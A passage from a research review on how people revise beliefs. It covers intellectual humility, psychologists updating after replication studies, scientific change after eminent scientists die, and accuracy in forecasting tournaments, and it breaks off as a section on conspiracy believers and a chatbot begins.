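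Gollwitzer, Bao and Oettingen (2024), in *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs*, tested whether humble people revise false beliefs. They recruited Americans who thought that childhood vaccines can be unsafe, and others who thought that the 2020 presidential election had been rigged against Trump. Participants filled in three humility questionnaires and rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100. They could then open as many as five short texts with evidence against it, or move on. Afterwards they rated the belief again.

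| | Vaccines | 2020 election |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 495 | 389 |
| Average belief before and after | 47.6 and 47.7 | 72.5 and 69.0 |
| Texts opened, per extra point of humility (1–7 scale) | 30% more | 28% more |
| Change in belief per text opened | −0.64 points | −1.66 points |
| Change in belief per extra point of humility | −0.39 points (could be chance) | −1.43 points (*p* = 0.068) |
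| The same, two months later | Not measured | −5.93 points |

Humbler people opened more of the texts, and people who opened more texts revised their beliefs further, but humility did not clearly predict revision itself in either study. Humility did have an indirect effect through the texts, but it was tiny. Near the average level of humility, people who scored one point higher opened slightly less than half a text more. Multiplying this by the effect of each text gives about 0.3 points of revision on the vaccine scale and 0.7 on the election scale. These figures may be too high, because participants chose what to read, and those who opened the texts may already have been prepared to change their minds.

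Humbler participants started out more convinced that the election was rigged, by about six points for each point of humility. Two months later that difference had disappeared, so their belief had fallen more than other people's, but only to about the same level. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggest that humble people paid more attention to the evidence that emerged in the meantime, since reading the texts in the experiment did not explain the change. Only 198 of the 389 people took part in the follow-up, which began on the day of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

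Dawson, Julku and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-based scientific thinking and decision-making in everyday life*, studied people making a real decision. Participants read six online articles of varying quality about whether peat is a renewable fuel, a disputed question in Finland, and decided how to vote on a petition. The researchers had sorted a large set of traits into four groups, one of which was open-mindedness to new information. They report that curiosity, positive attitudes to science, cognitive flexibility and concern for others were related to how people read the articles and judged their reliability, but they do not include open-mindedness among these traits.

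### Changes that people do not notice

People may also be poor judges of their own open-mindedness, like the students who misremembered their earlier views on spanking. The Journalist's Resource reports that Wolfe and Williams ran that experiment with 128 students and got the same result in a second experiment. Listing arguments on both sides did not improve students' recall. Wolfe and Williams think people rebuild their earlier opinion from what is in their mind now.

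They suggest that people who don't notice their beliefs changing may conclude that their beliefs are more fixed than they are, and so become less willing to consider opposing information. This could make some people rate themselves as less open-minded than they are, while the wish to look good pushes ratings up. Researchers can't tell from a questionnaire which influence is stronger. The problem is worst for questions that ask people to describe themselves. Most AOT statements are instead about how people should think, so people can respond without remembering past changes in their beliefs, but also without ever having changed their minds.

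### Writing the other side's arguments

Brand and colleagues wanted a test that people can't pass by claiming to be open-minded. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "Ideological Turing Test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person. People pass if they can state their opponents' view well enough to be taken for one of them.

Researchers recruited 600 people, 100 on each side of three British disputes: Brexit, COVID-19 vaccines and veganism. Each person wrote three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how far they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. A reason written in imitation of an opponent passed if genuine supporters of that position agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with each other's reasons. About 54% of the imitations passed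 on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism, and neither side was clearly better at imitating the other. The researchers had removed insults and rewritten everything in the first person, so the writers may have had more trouble passing in a real argument.

People who passed thought somewhat better of their opponents. The effect was small on Brexit, where 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, the size of the effect depended on the pass mark. When a reason passed only if readers agreed with it outright, 70% of those who passed and 44% of those who failed denied that their opponents were immoral. Under the standard described above, the figures were 58% and 56%. Non-vegans are lukewarm about almost any argument on the subject, including their own side's, so vegans who imitated them rarely won outright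 agreement. The larger gap probably arose because few vegans passed, and vegans may be more inclined than others to see the issue as a moral one.

Spending more time researching a topic, or discussing it with opponents, did not make people more likely to pass the test. Brand and colleagues conclude that open-mindedness may depend on someone's experience of a subject rather than being a lasting trait, which fits the finding that myside bias varies from issue to issue. Their test is limited as a measure of belief revision, because a skilled lawyer can state the other side's case perfectly with no intention of accepting it. But it does measure a skill that honest revision needs, since people can't weigh an argument they have misunderstood.

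### Raising scores with a short message

If open-mindedness can be taught, prompting people to think about their own beliefs might be enough to teach it. In *Thinking about Believing*, the gene-editing experiment, both groups of students shifted their views towards those in a passage that opposed them. Students who had considered how the passage fitted with their beliefs shifted more than those who had considered its grammar, but with 155 students the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.055).

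Biddlestone, Maertens and colleagues (2023), in *Teach a Person to Think*, tried to make people more open-minded. They compare their method to a vaccine because it warns people about a weakness in their thinking before they meet misinformation. Participants read a message of about 300 words on the dangers of not thinking open-mindedly. It listed five pitfalls, including overconfidence and looking only for evidence that supports one's own view. It also said that 80% of people in a survey thought they should search more for information on both sides.

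Dolan (2025), in *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation*, tested the effects of reading a message in two preregistered experiments, with 462 and 464 participants. The comparison group read no message in the first experiment and sorted words in the second. In both, people who read the message scored higher on actively open-minded thinking (AOT). In the first, they were also better at telling real headlines from fake ones, less willing to share the fake ones and less inclined to believe conspiracy theories. In the second, they were better at spotting fake news, but the direct effect on conspiracy beliefs was smaller. In the researchers' statistical models, the rise in AOT scores accounted for most of the benefit.

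The rise in AOT scores is the weakest evidence here. Participants read that open-minded thinking is good and that most people want more of it, and shortly afterwards rated statements praising it. Many could have agreed out of politeness. The message also linked closed-minded thinking to belief in conspiracy theories, which gave participants a hint about how to answer the questions on conspiracy theories too. Better judgement of headlines is stronger evidence, since people can't achieve it just by guessing what the researchers want. It could still come from greater alertness to misinformation, which the message also mentioned, rather than from open-mindedness.

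Biddlestone told Dolan that people might not read such a long text outside a laboratory, and that it is still unclear whether repeated messages would have larger or longer-lasting effects. The participants judged headlines and did not face evidence against their own opinions. High AOT scores are not associated with less myside bias, so there is little reason to expect that raising the scores with a message would reduce it.

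## Research psychologists after replication studies

Psychologists are trained to weigh evidence, and in the 2010s their own field gave them plenty of reason to revise their beliefs. Teams of laboratories reran well-known experiments with much larger samples, and many of the original results did not reappear. Three of the largest projects together reproduced 55% of 51 prominent findings. *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021), a doctoral dissertation, tracked what psychologists believed before and after they saw such results. McDiarmid also published the study in *Nature Human Behaviour* with Alexa Tullett, Paul Smaldino and three others.

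### Two surveys, more than a year apart

The first survey took place before the replication results were public. It had 1,820 participants, all of whom were supposed to be graduate students in psychology or more senior. Each read summaries of three published findings from a pool of 35 that Many Labs 2, Many Labs 5 and two smaller replication reports were about to retest. In one of the original studies, people looked at a blank map of an imaginary city and marked where a rich or a poor person might live. Americans put the rich person further north than the poor person, and people in Hong Kong did the opposite. The study had 180 participants and found an effect of *d* = 0.68. The replication team planned to recruit about 2,350.

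For each finding, participants estimated the true size of the effect and the probability that it was larger than *d* = 0.1, below which McDiarmid counted an effect as trivial. They also said how much they wanted the finding to hold up. A randomly chosen group then read the plan for the replication and predicted what they would believe after each of six possible results, from −0.15 to 1.8.

Between 12 and 18 months later, participants read the real results and answered again, with no reminder of their first answers. Many Labs 5 and one of the smaller reports were not ready in time, so most of the evidence came from *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018). After dropouts and exclusions, 1,096 psychologists remained.

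### How far they moved

The table separates cases where the replication should have lowered a person's confidence from cases where it should have raised it. Confidence here means the average probability that the effect is larger than 0.1.

| | Confidence should fall (1,285 cases) | Confidence should rise (898 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the replication | 63% | 68% |
| Predicted by participants | 31% | 70% |
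| After the replication | 28% | 80% |
| Bayesian benchmark | 5% | 97% |

These revisions were large compared with most of those in the political studies, and they were in the right direction. But psychologists moved only about 60% of the way to the benchmark when their confidence should have fallen, and about 40% when it should have risen. Converted into odds, the averages imply that they treated a disappointing replication as roughly 4-to-1 evidence, compared with about 30 to 1 under the model. Card players in the experiments by Augenblick and colleagues also revised their beliefs too little when the evidence was strong.

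McDiarmid had expected people to predict larger changes than they would make, because it is easy to be open-minded about a hypothetical result. Instead, they predicted smaller ones. UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021) reports that psychologists predicted their revisions well, which is true of the downward revisions in the table. But they expected encouraging replications to have almost no effect on their confidence, which rose by 12 points.

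Some of that second gap may come from the method. McDiarmid had predictions for only six possible results and drew straight lines between them. If someone expected to be 60% confident after an effect of 0.2 and 90% confident after 0.6, the line gives 75% for an effect of 0.4, though that person might well have said 85%.

### What the model assumes

McDiarmid's model turns each person's two answers into a bell curve of possible effect sizes. Some pairs of answers did not fit any bell curve, so the model left them out. It then averages the curve with the replication result, giving more weight to the more precise of the two. In McDiarmid's example, a psychologist guesses that an effect is 0.25 and is 85% sure that it exceeds 0.1, which implies a standard deviation of 0.145. The replication finds 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. The replication's weight is 1/0.05², or 400, against about 48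 for the psychologist's belief. The combined estimate is 0.07, and the psychologist's confidence that the effect exceeds 0.1 should fall to 27%.

The calculation assumes that the replication is a fair test of the original effect, which psychologists often dispute. The replication of the map study used computer screens instead of pencil and paper, and the original researchers warned that this might affect the result, since people associate "up" with "good" and north is up on an upright screen.

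A reader who shares this worry should widen the replication's margin of error to account for it. Recruiting more participants doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every laboratory that changed the procedure made the same change. The next table reworks McDiarmid's example for a psychologist who thinks that changes in procedure could have shifted the result in either direction.

| Typical shift the reader allows for (*d*) | Confidence after the replication |
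|---|---|
| None (McDiarmid's model) | 27% |
| 0.05 | 43% |
| 0.10 | 61% |
| 0.15 | 71% |

A shift of 0.1 is half of what psychologists call a small effect, so even a modest doubt can justify a much smaller revision. The example is more sensitive than most real cases, though, because it ends at 27%, while the average benchmark was 5%.

The doubt can also be expressed as the chance that the replication has no bearing on the original finding. On the averages in the first table, a psychologist who put that chance at 40% would have been right to end at 28%. That is a lot of distrust, but some critics of replication probably feel it. After an encouraging replication, the chance would have to be about 60%, which is much harder to defend because a clumsy procedure can explain why an effect vanished but rarely why one turned up. Some participants may just have been reluctant to give an answer as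 high as 97%.

McDiarmid tested whether distrust of the replications explained the shortfall by keeping only the cases in which people gave the replication the best possible ratings, "high quality" with "minor contextual differences" from the original. Their confidence fell to 17% on average when the model's figure was 4%, and rose to 83% when it was 98%. So distrust explains some of the shortfall but probably not all of it. The test is fairly rough, because a three-point scale can't separate someone who trusts a study completely from someone who has a few reservations. People also rated the studies after seeing the results, and those who had already accepted a result may have rated the study more favorably.

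The assumed bell curve matters less. People's earlier beliefs would have to be about 2.75 times narrower than those in the model for their revisions to match its predictions.

### Did psychologists protect findings they liked?

If people who believed strongly in an original finding were protecting that belief, they should have found more fault with a replication once they knew that it contradicted the finding. The group that made predictions had rated each replication's quality before seeing its results, so McDiarmid could compare their ratings before and after. When the evidence called for less confidence, people who had believed more strongly in the original raised their quality ratings slightly less than others did (β = −0.09, *p* = 0.036). The link was no longer significant when McDiarmid compared people who had given the same rating beforehand (*p* = 0.089). Strong believers were also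 not significantly more likely to find differences between the replication and the original (*p* = 0.30).

The more psychologists wanted a finding to hold up, the more they lowered their confidence after a disappointing replication, by an extra 8.4 points for each step on the five-point scale of investment. This is presumably because they started out more confident. Among those who started out equally confident, each step of investment was associated with ending 2.2 points higher (*p* = 0.043). This difference is consistent with motivated reasoning, but it is small compared with the 23 points by which the average psychologist fell short of the benchmark.

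The study is still a weak test of motivated reasoning. Few psychologists are likely to care much whether Americans picture the rich living in the north, and the people with a real stake in a finding are those who built careers on it. McDiarmid also points out that psychologists could easily have guessed the study's purpose and revised their beliefs more than usual to avoid looking biased.

Psychologists who rated themselves as more expert than the average psychologist in confirmation bias and motivated reasoning did not revise their beliefs more than others did (β = 0.009).

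Intellectual humility predicted revision among the psychologists, though it had not clearly done so among members of the public who read about vaccines and the 2020 election. Each extra point on the humility questionnaire was associated with 5.5 more points of revision in the right direction (β = 0.086, *p* < 0.001). Since psychologists revised too little on average, the humbler ones tended to end up closer to the benchmark. But a correlation of that size accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and a psychologist of above-average humility would have about a 53% chance of revising more than average. Participants also filled in the questionnaire right after giving their new estimates, so those who had just changed their minds had a new reason to call themselves humble.

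McDiarmid did not test anyone's reasoning ability, so the study can't show whether the psychologists who revised most were the best reasoners.

### Other researchers, and people who make policy

The Metascience conference abstract *How do Researchers Update Their Beliefs?* reports the opposite error, in which researchers revised their beliefs too much. It describes 214 scientists who were helping to run one or more of six replication projects. They gave their beliefs before collecting data, after seeing their own laboratory's result, and after seeing everyone's. When a result was not statistically significant, their belief in the hypothesis fell sharply, and the size of the effect made little difference.

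The two findings may be compatible. One laboratory's sample is usually small, so a non-significant result from it is weak evidence, and people tend to overreact to weak evidence. McDiarmid's participants saw only the pooled results, which were strong evidence. This explanation is a guess, because the abstract does not specify at which stage the scientists overreacted.

Relying on significance would produce errors of both kinds, because it turns evidence of any strength into a yes or a no. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) showed researchers sets of four experiments testing the same theory. The researchers believed the theory more when more of the four results were significant. They believed it less if they assumed *p*-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant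 result. But their belief did not depend on whether the replications were preregistered, even though preregistration exists largely to prevent *p*-hacking.

Researchers also revise their beliefs after analysing data themselves. In a 2024 paper, *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, many teams examined whether religious people report higher well-being. Afterwards, 45% of the teams rated the hypothesis more likely than before, 10% rated it less likely and 45% gave the same rating. The share who considered it likely rose from 74% to 95%. The scale had only four points, so a team that started at the top could not report greater confidence.

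Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared researchers with the people who use their work. They surveyed about 400 government officials, aid-agency staff and researchers, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants imagined a programme, such as cash transfers to families, in a place where 90% of children were enrolled in school. They assigned probabilities to the possible effects on enrolment before and after seeing invented results from two studies. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the results included one well above or one well below the person's estimate, and how wide the confidence intervals were.

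People revised their beliefs more after good news than after bad, and they gave too little weight to the confidence intervals. Someone with both habits could end up expecting an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule implies, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. Officials started with higher expectations than researchers and were more confident in them, although they knew less about the programmes. The three groups did not differ significantly in how they revised their beliefs. Each group was so small that the study could have missed a modest difference, but it found no evidence that research training corrects either habit.

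People were more attentive to a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. Brazilian mayors also seem to use sample size as a cue. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2019) worked with 2,150 municipalities and found that mayors and other officials would pay to learn research results, revised their beliefs after learning them, and put more value on larger studies.

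### When an eminent scientist dies

The psychologists in McDiarmid's study cut their confidence by more than half after reading a one-page summary. That is more revision than the physicist Max Planck would have expected, since he thought that scientists rarely convince their opponents, and that a new idea wins because the opponents die and younger people grow up with it. But Planck was talking about scientists who had something to defend, while the psychologists were mostly judging other people's findings.

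*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked for evidence of this in the life sciences. It identified 452 leading researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and the 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had recently published. It then compared those subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists had not died.

After a death, papers in the subfield by the scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The rise grew over time and offset the co-authors' decline within five years. Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions, but they drew on more recent ideas and tended not to cite the dead scientist. The number of their papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations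 rose by about 38%.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the great scientists had deliberately blocked better ideas, as Planck's explanation would have it. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award federal health research grants, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders preferred not to challenge a dominant figure. More newcomers arrived where the dead scientist had been especially eminent, and there are hints that they stayed away where the surviving co-authors controlled funding.

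Publication counts are a poor guide to whether anyone changed their mind, because a subfield can take a new direction when different people write the papers, even if nobody's beliefs change. The dead scientists might have welcomed the new work if outsiders had dared to offer it. Azoulay and colleagues stress that the newcomers did not necessarily contradict them, because new approaches often grew up alongside the old ones. The newcomers didn't publish more in total, so some other subfield lost the papers that this one gained.

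Other researchers have directly tested a separate question, whether established scientists are slower than novices to accept a revolutionary idea. Azoulay and colleagues cite three such studies, published between 1978 and 1995, and conclude that the claim that established scientists are slower has received little support.

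## Forecasting tournaments

In most of the studies so far, researchers had to work out how far a belief should have moved, and McDiarmid's benchmark for psychologists depended on how fair a test each replication was. Forecasts of public events need no such benchmark, because once the outcome is known, researchers can check whether the people who revised their forecasts came closer to the truth.

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence services, launched a tournament in which five university-based teams competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, a team that included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. IARPA chose the questions. One, released in November 2011, asked whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through 31 January 2012. Others asked whether North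 Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date, or whether the ratings agency Moody's would downgrade Greek debt. Questions stayed open for about three and a half months on average.

The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of tests. They chose which questions to answer, gave probabilities, and could revise them until the question closed. Those who answered at least 25 questions in a season received $150 or $250 regardless of accuracy, and the only reward for accuracy was a place on a leaderboard.

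### Scoring a forecast that changes

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is 2 × (1 − *f*)², where *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, one that gave 100% to the wrong answer scores 2, and 50% always scores 0.5. The project scored each forecaster every day, carried the last forecast forward until the forecaster changed it, and averaged the daily scores.

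Suppose a question is open for 90 days and the event does not happen. One forecaster starts at 70%, drops to 40% after a month and to 10% after two, while another stays at 70% throughout.

| | Days 1–30 | Days 31–60 | Days 61–90 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from 70% to 40% to 10% | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Stays at 70% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The forecaster who revised scores much better than the stubborn one, but a bad first month leaves their average only slightly better than a constant forecast of 50%. If the event had happened, the same revisions would have scored 0.84, worse than the stubborn forecaster's 0.18. Revision therefore improves the score only when it follows good evidence.

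Exaggerating confidence also worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 for saying so and 0.50 for saying 90%. But a single outcome can't show that a 70% forecast was wrong, because events with a 30% chance do happen. Researchers have to average scores over many questions to get a good measure of skill.

### What the accurate forecasters had in common

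Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 forecasts. Their average score was 0.30 (lower is better), against 0.53 for someone who treated every possible answer as equally likely. The 100 best and 100 worst forecasters on the first 25 questions stayed about half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years.

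The table gives the correlation of each measure with accuracy, with the signs reversed so that a positive number means better forecasts.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 | 24% |
| Time spent deliberating before a forecast | 0.30 | 9% |
| Working in a team (randomly assigned) | 0.30 | 9% |
| Pattern-completion test (fluid intelligence) | 0.23 | 5% |
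| Political knowledge, two tests combined | 0.22 | 5% |
| Training in probability (randomly assigned) | 0.17 | 3% |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.15 | 2% |
| Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) | 0.10 | 1% |
| Number of questions attempted | −0.07 (could be chance) | under 1% |

How often people revised their forecasts was the best predictor of accuracy. A forecaster who revised more often than average had about a 66% chance of being more accurate than average, compared with 57% for one who scored above average on the pattern test and 53% for one who did so on actively open-minded thinking (AOT). Measures of ability, knowledge and open-mindedness taken beforehand together accounted for about 10% of the variation in accuracy, while frequency of revision and deliberation time accounted for 29%.

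People who said they valued open-mindedness revised barely more often than others (a correlation of 0.05). This may be partly because the sample scored high on actively open-minded thinking (AOT), averaging 5.9 out of 7, which left little room to distinguish between people.

Practice seemed to reduce the advantage of more able forecasters. Scores on the pattern test correlated with accuracy at 0.22 over the first 50 questions but only 0.10 over the last 50. Mellers and colleagues think two years of practice with regular feedback let others catch up. The evidence for this is indirect, because the later questions may also have suited able people less, and answering more questions did not make anyone more accurate.

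Part of the link between frequent revision and accuracy comes from timing. Forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches, because someone who looks again on 30 January can see that Assad is still president. Mellers and colleagues averaged the scores of all the forecasts a person made on a question, so people who added late forecasts added easy ones. When the researchers scored only first forecasts, the link with revision disappeared, which suggests that frequent revisers did not begin with better judgement. Revising a forecast as the deadline nears is still following the evidence, but it takes less skill.

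### How often people revised and how far

How often forecasters revise doesn't show whether they make small adjustments or swing between extremes. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) separated the two patterns using data from all four years of the tournament. The analysis covered 515 forecasters who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions.

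The researchers give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance that Assad will fall at 25%, enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. This forecaster's update frequency is three, because the researchers counted the first forecast and the two changes but counted the repeated 25% separately, as a confirmation. The update size is 28 points, the average of the 20-point and 36-point moves. The average person made two forecasts per question, the first one and a single revision of 20 points.

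The researchers measured revision on one half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half, so that luck on a question could not produce a link between the two. People who revised more often were more accurate (correlation 0.32), and people who made larger revisions were less accurate (−0.45). Confirmations on their own had almost no relation to accuracy. The next table splits forecasters at the median of 1.6 forecasts per question and the median revision of 19 points.

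| Revisions | Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

Calibration error is low when events a person calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is high when a person gives clearly different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. The best group did better than the worst on both measures, but discrimination accounts for about 85% of its lead.

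The top 2% of forecasters in a season became "superforecasters" and worked in teams the next year. They averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and changed them by only 11 points at a time. Among superforecasters, however, revising more often was no longer clearly associated with greater accuracy, perhaps because the number of useful revisions is limited.

### Why small revisions went with accuracy

Forecasters who made small revisions began near the right answer and had little to correct. The link between small revisions and accuracy was almost three times as strong for first forecasts as for last ones. How often forecasters revised was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts but was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last ones, as frequent revisers caught up with events as they unfolded.

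Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, because total movement (the sum of the squared revisions) should on average equal the fall in uncertainty. A forecaster who starts at 50% has an uncertainty of 0.25, and if they reach the outcome in two steps, each will typically be about 35 points. A forecaster who knows that such events are rare and starts at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.09, and if they take five steps, each will typically be about 13 points. Both are equally good Bayesians, but the second knew more at the start and updated more often.

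Large swings were mostly a sign of a poor first forecast. To test whether the swings also reduced accuracy, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions would have made scores worse by as much as 4%, while revisions 20% to 30% larger would have improved them by only 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have gained from moving further and 25% from moving less. Telling people to revise in small steps would therefore have made them less accurate, even though the people who did so naturally were the most accurate.

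A second check seems to contradict this, because forecasters on average moved too much relative to the fall in their uncertainty. Only those who made small revisions moved about the right amount. Both results can be true. Suppose someone goes from 50% to 80% and then to 30% on an event that does not happen. The movement is 0.34 and the fall in uncertainty is only 0.04, so the forecaster has moved far too much, yet the last forecast should have been lower. People who overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as card players do, would produce forecasts like these.

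The tournament also included an experiment, which gave a randomly chosen half of the volunteers about an hour of training in how to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened before), combine sources and update on news. The training did not advise small revisions. It improved accuracy by 8% to 10%, and trained people's revisions were 12% smaller (*p* = 0.012). They also revised 15% more often, though this could be chance (*p* = 0.075). The researchers estimated that smaller revisions accounted for 29% of the benefit of training, with a range from 9% to 55%. The evidence for that estimate is weaker than the evidence that training helped, because the researchers did not randomly assign the size of revisions. Training may have improved first forecasts, which would both raise accuracy and leave less to revise.

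Ability and open-mindedness were associated with different revision habits. Forecasters with higher fluid intelligence made smaller revisions but did not make them more often. Those who scored higher on AOT and political knowledge revised more often, but their revisions were no smaller. The split is not perfect, since the pattern test had correlated with revision frequency at 0.17 in the earlier sample. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has said that people who are right a lot often change their minds. The tournament results support this claim, provided that the changes are small.

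These habits were also stable. How often a person revised their forecasts on one half of their questions correlated at 0.98 with how often they did so on the other half, and the size of their revisions correlated at 0.79. In the political studies by Bowes and colleagues, by contrast, how far a person revised one belief did little to predict how far they revised the next. But the tournament figures are averages over dozens of questions, which cancel out most of the noise. A correlation of 0.79 between halves of that length implies that the sizes of a person's revisions on any two questions correlated at only about 0.15 to 0.2. The size of a person's revisions is a lasting characteristic, but measuring it takes many questions.

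### Looking longer before deciding

If AOT goes with frequent revision, this may be because open-minded people seek more information. Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, tested this with the seven-statement AOT questionnaire also used in the tournament. In the first of three studies, 183 people saw a jumble of objects, such as 47 balls in four colours, on a screen for four seconds. They could look again as many times as they liked. They then said which type was most common, rated their confidence, and gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the total number.

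People chose the right type 72% of the time and felt 69% sure on average, so their confidence was about right. Their ranges were far too narrow and contained the true total only 52% of the time. Those who looked more often chose the right type more often (a correlation of 0.42), and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Of four thinking styles, including need for cognition, only actively open-minded thinking predicted both how often people looked and how well they did. It accounted for 6% of the variation in looking and 3% of the variation in correct choices, and the extra looking explained the better choices.

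In the second study, the researchers let 220 other people look exactly two, five or eight times. AOT was then unrelated to performance. High scorers seem to have done better in the first study because they kept looking, rather than because they made better use of what they saw. But the result is of little use for judging how they treat evidence against their own views, because people have no prior opinion about the colours of balls on a screen.

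The third study asked 200 people to predict ten American football games from an unnamed week of a past season. Before each prediction they could request up to ten facts, such as a team's record or its injuries. High AOT scorers again requested more. In the six games that the team with the better record won, they made more correct predictions and were less overconfident. In the four upsets, people who had requested more facts did much worse (−0.50), and high AOT scorers did slightly worse too, though that could be chance (*p* = 0.07). Gathering evidence helps only to the extent that the evidence favors the correct prediction, so Haran and colleagues expect it to improve accuracy over many predictions but not on every one.

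### What the correlations leave open

Forecasters in the tournament chose how often to revise, so something else may explain both frequent revision and accuracy. Effort is the obvious candidate, because frequent revisers logged in more often, attempted more questions and clicked on more news links. Someone who reads about Syria every day will revise more and also know more. The link remained when Mellers and colleagues controlled for ability, knowledge and the time people spent before forecasting, but they did not measure how much people read elsewhere.

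Effort explains the size of revisions less well. People who made small revisions logged in less often than others and clicked on no more news, yet they were more accurate. Ability and good first estimates explain their advantage better. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review more than 40 possible signs of forecasting skill. They stress that the relationships are correlational, and so more useful for picking forecasters than for becoming a better one. To find out whether revising makes people more accurate, researchers would have to prompt a random half of the forecasters to reconsider and leave the others alone.

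The volunteers were also unusually able. They averaged 2.10 out of 3 on the Cognitive Reflection Test, nearly the same as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2.18), and beat first-year students at the University of Toronto on the pattern test. Ability predicts accuracy less well in a sample where it varies less. If the volunteers' scores were only 60% as spread out as the general public's, a correlation of 0.4 in the public would shrink to about 0.25 in the tournament. The modest figures for intelligence are therefore probably too low for people in general. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, also found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy over two seasons of another tournament.

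Most of the questions had nothing to do with the forecasters' identities. Three quarters of the volunteers in the first two years were American citizens, and a forecast about the leadership of Zimbabwe would have put few of their friendships at risk. They had also joined a contest that ranked people by accuracy. The tournament shows how people revise their beliefs when they want to be right and have few competing motives, so it does not test Kahan's claim that skilled reasoners defend their group's beliefs. Atanasov and colleagues add that small revisions may suit world politics better than areas where one event can completely change the forecast, such as sports or drug trials.

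### Tests that pick out good forecasters

It takes months to find good forecasters by waiting for events, so researchers have looked for tests that do it in an hour. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), 170 people and later 1,194 others took a battery of tests that produced 20 scores. They also forecast quantities that change over time, such as economic figures. A single ability estimate from the battery correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.71 in the first group and 0.67 in the second, about three times the correlation for the pattern test in the tournament. But the battery was much longer, the sample was probably more varied, and forecasting a series of numbers draws more directly on skill with numbers than forecasting a coup does.

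One of the most informative tests measured belief revision with a version of the task with bags of coloured chips, scored by how close people come to Bayes' rule. Another measured denominator neglect, the tendency to think that 9 chances in 100 are better than 1 in 10 because 9 is the larger number. Helmer (2026), in *Bayesian Update*, found that scores on an easy version of the revision task correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.44. The correlation was 0.29 after Helmer controlled for scores on five denominator neglect questions.

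People who revise by the right amount when nothing is at stake also tend to forecast real events better. General ability could explain some of this, but probably not all. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a team led by the psychologist Mark Himmelstein, reports that skill at Bayesian reasoning and sensitivity to base rates predict accuracy even among people with equal scores on standard intelligence measures. The team's one-hour test, which includes real forecasting questions as well as reasoning tasks, accounts for 75% of the variation in accuracy. In an earlier version, reasoning tasks alone accounted for about 40%, according to *The forecasting proficiency test*, a post on Telling the Future by a former participant in the Good Judgment Project.

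The tests are better at identifying poor forecasters than at separating good ones from the best. The blog's author suspects that the tests miss whatever sets the best apart, which may include the habit of returning to a question. The 170 people in the first study by Merkle and colleagues made all their forecasts in one survey, so nobody could improve their forecasts by following the news and revising them over time.

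## Conspiracy believers who argued with a chatbot

The forecasters had little reason to prefer one answer to another, but conspiracy believers supposedly have strong reasons to keep their beliefs. Many psychologists have argued that people believe in conspiracies because these beliefs make them feel safer, more certain or more special, or tie them to a group. If so, facts alone should not persuade them. Earlier efforts to weaken such beliefs had achieved little.

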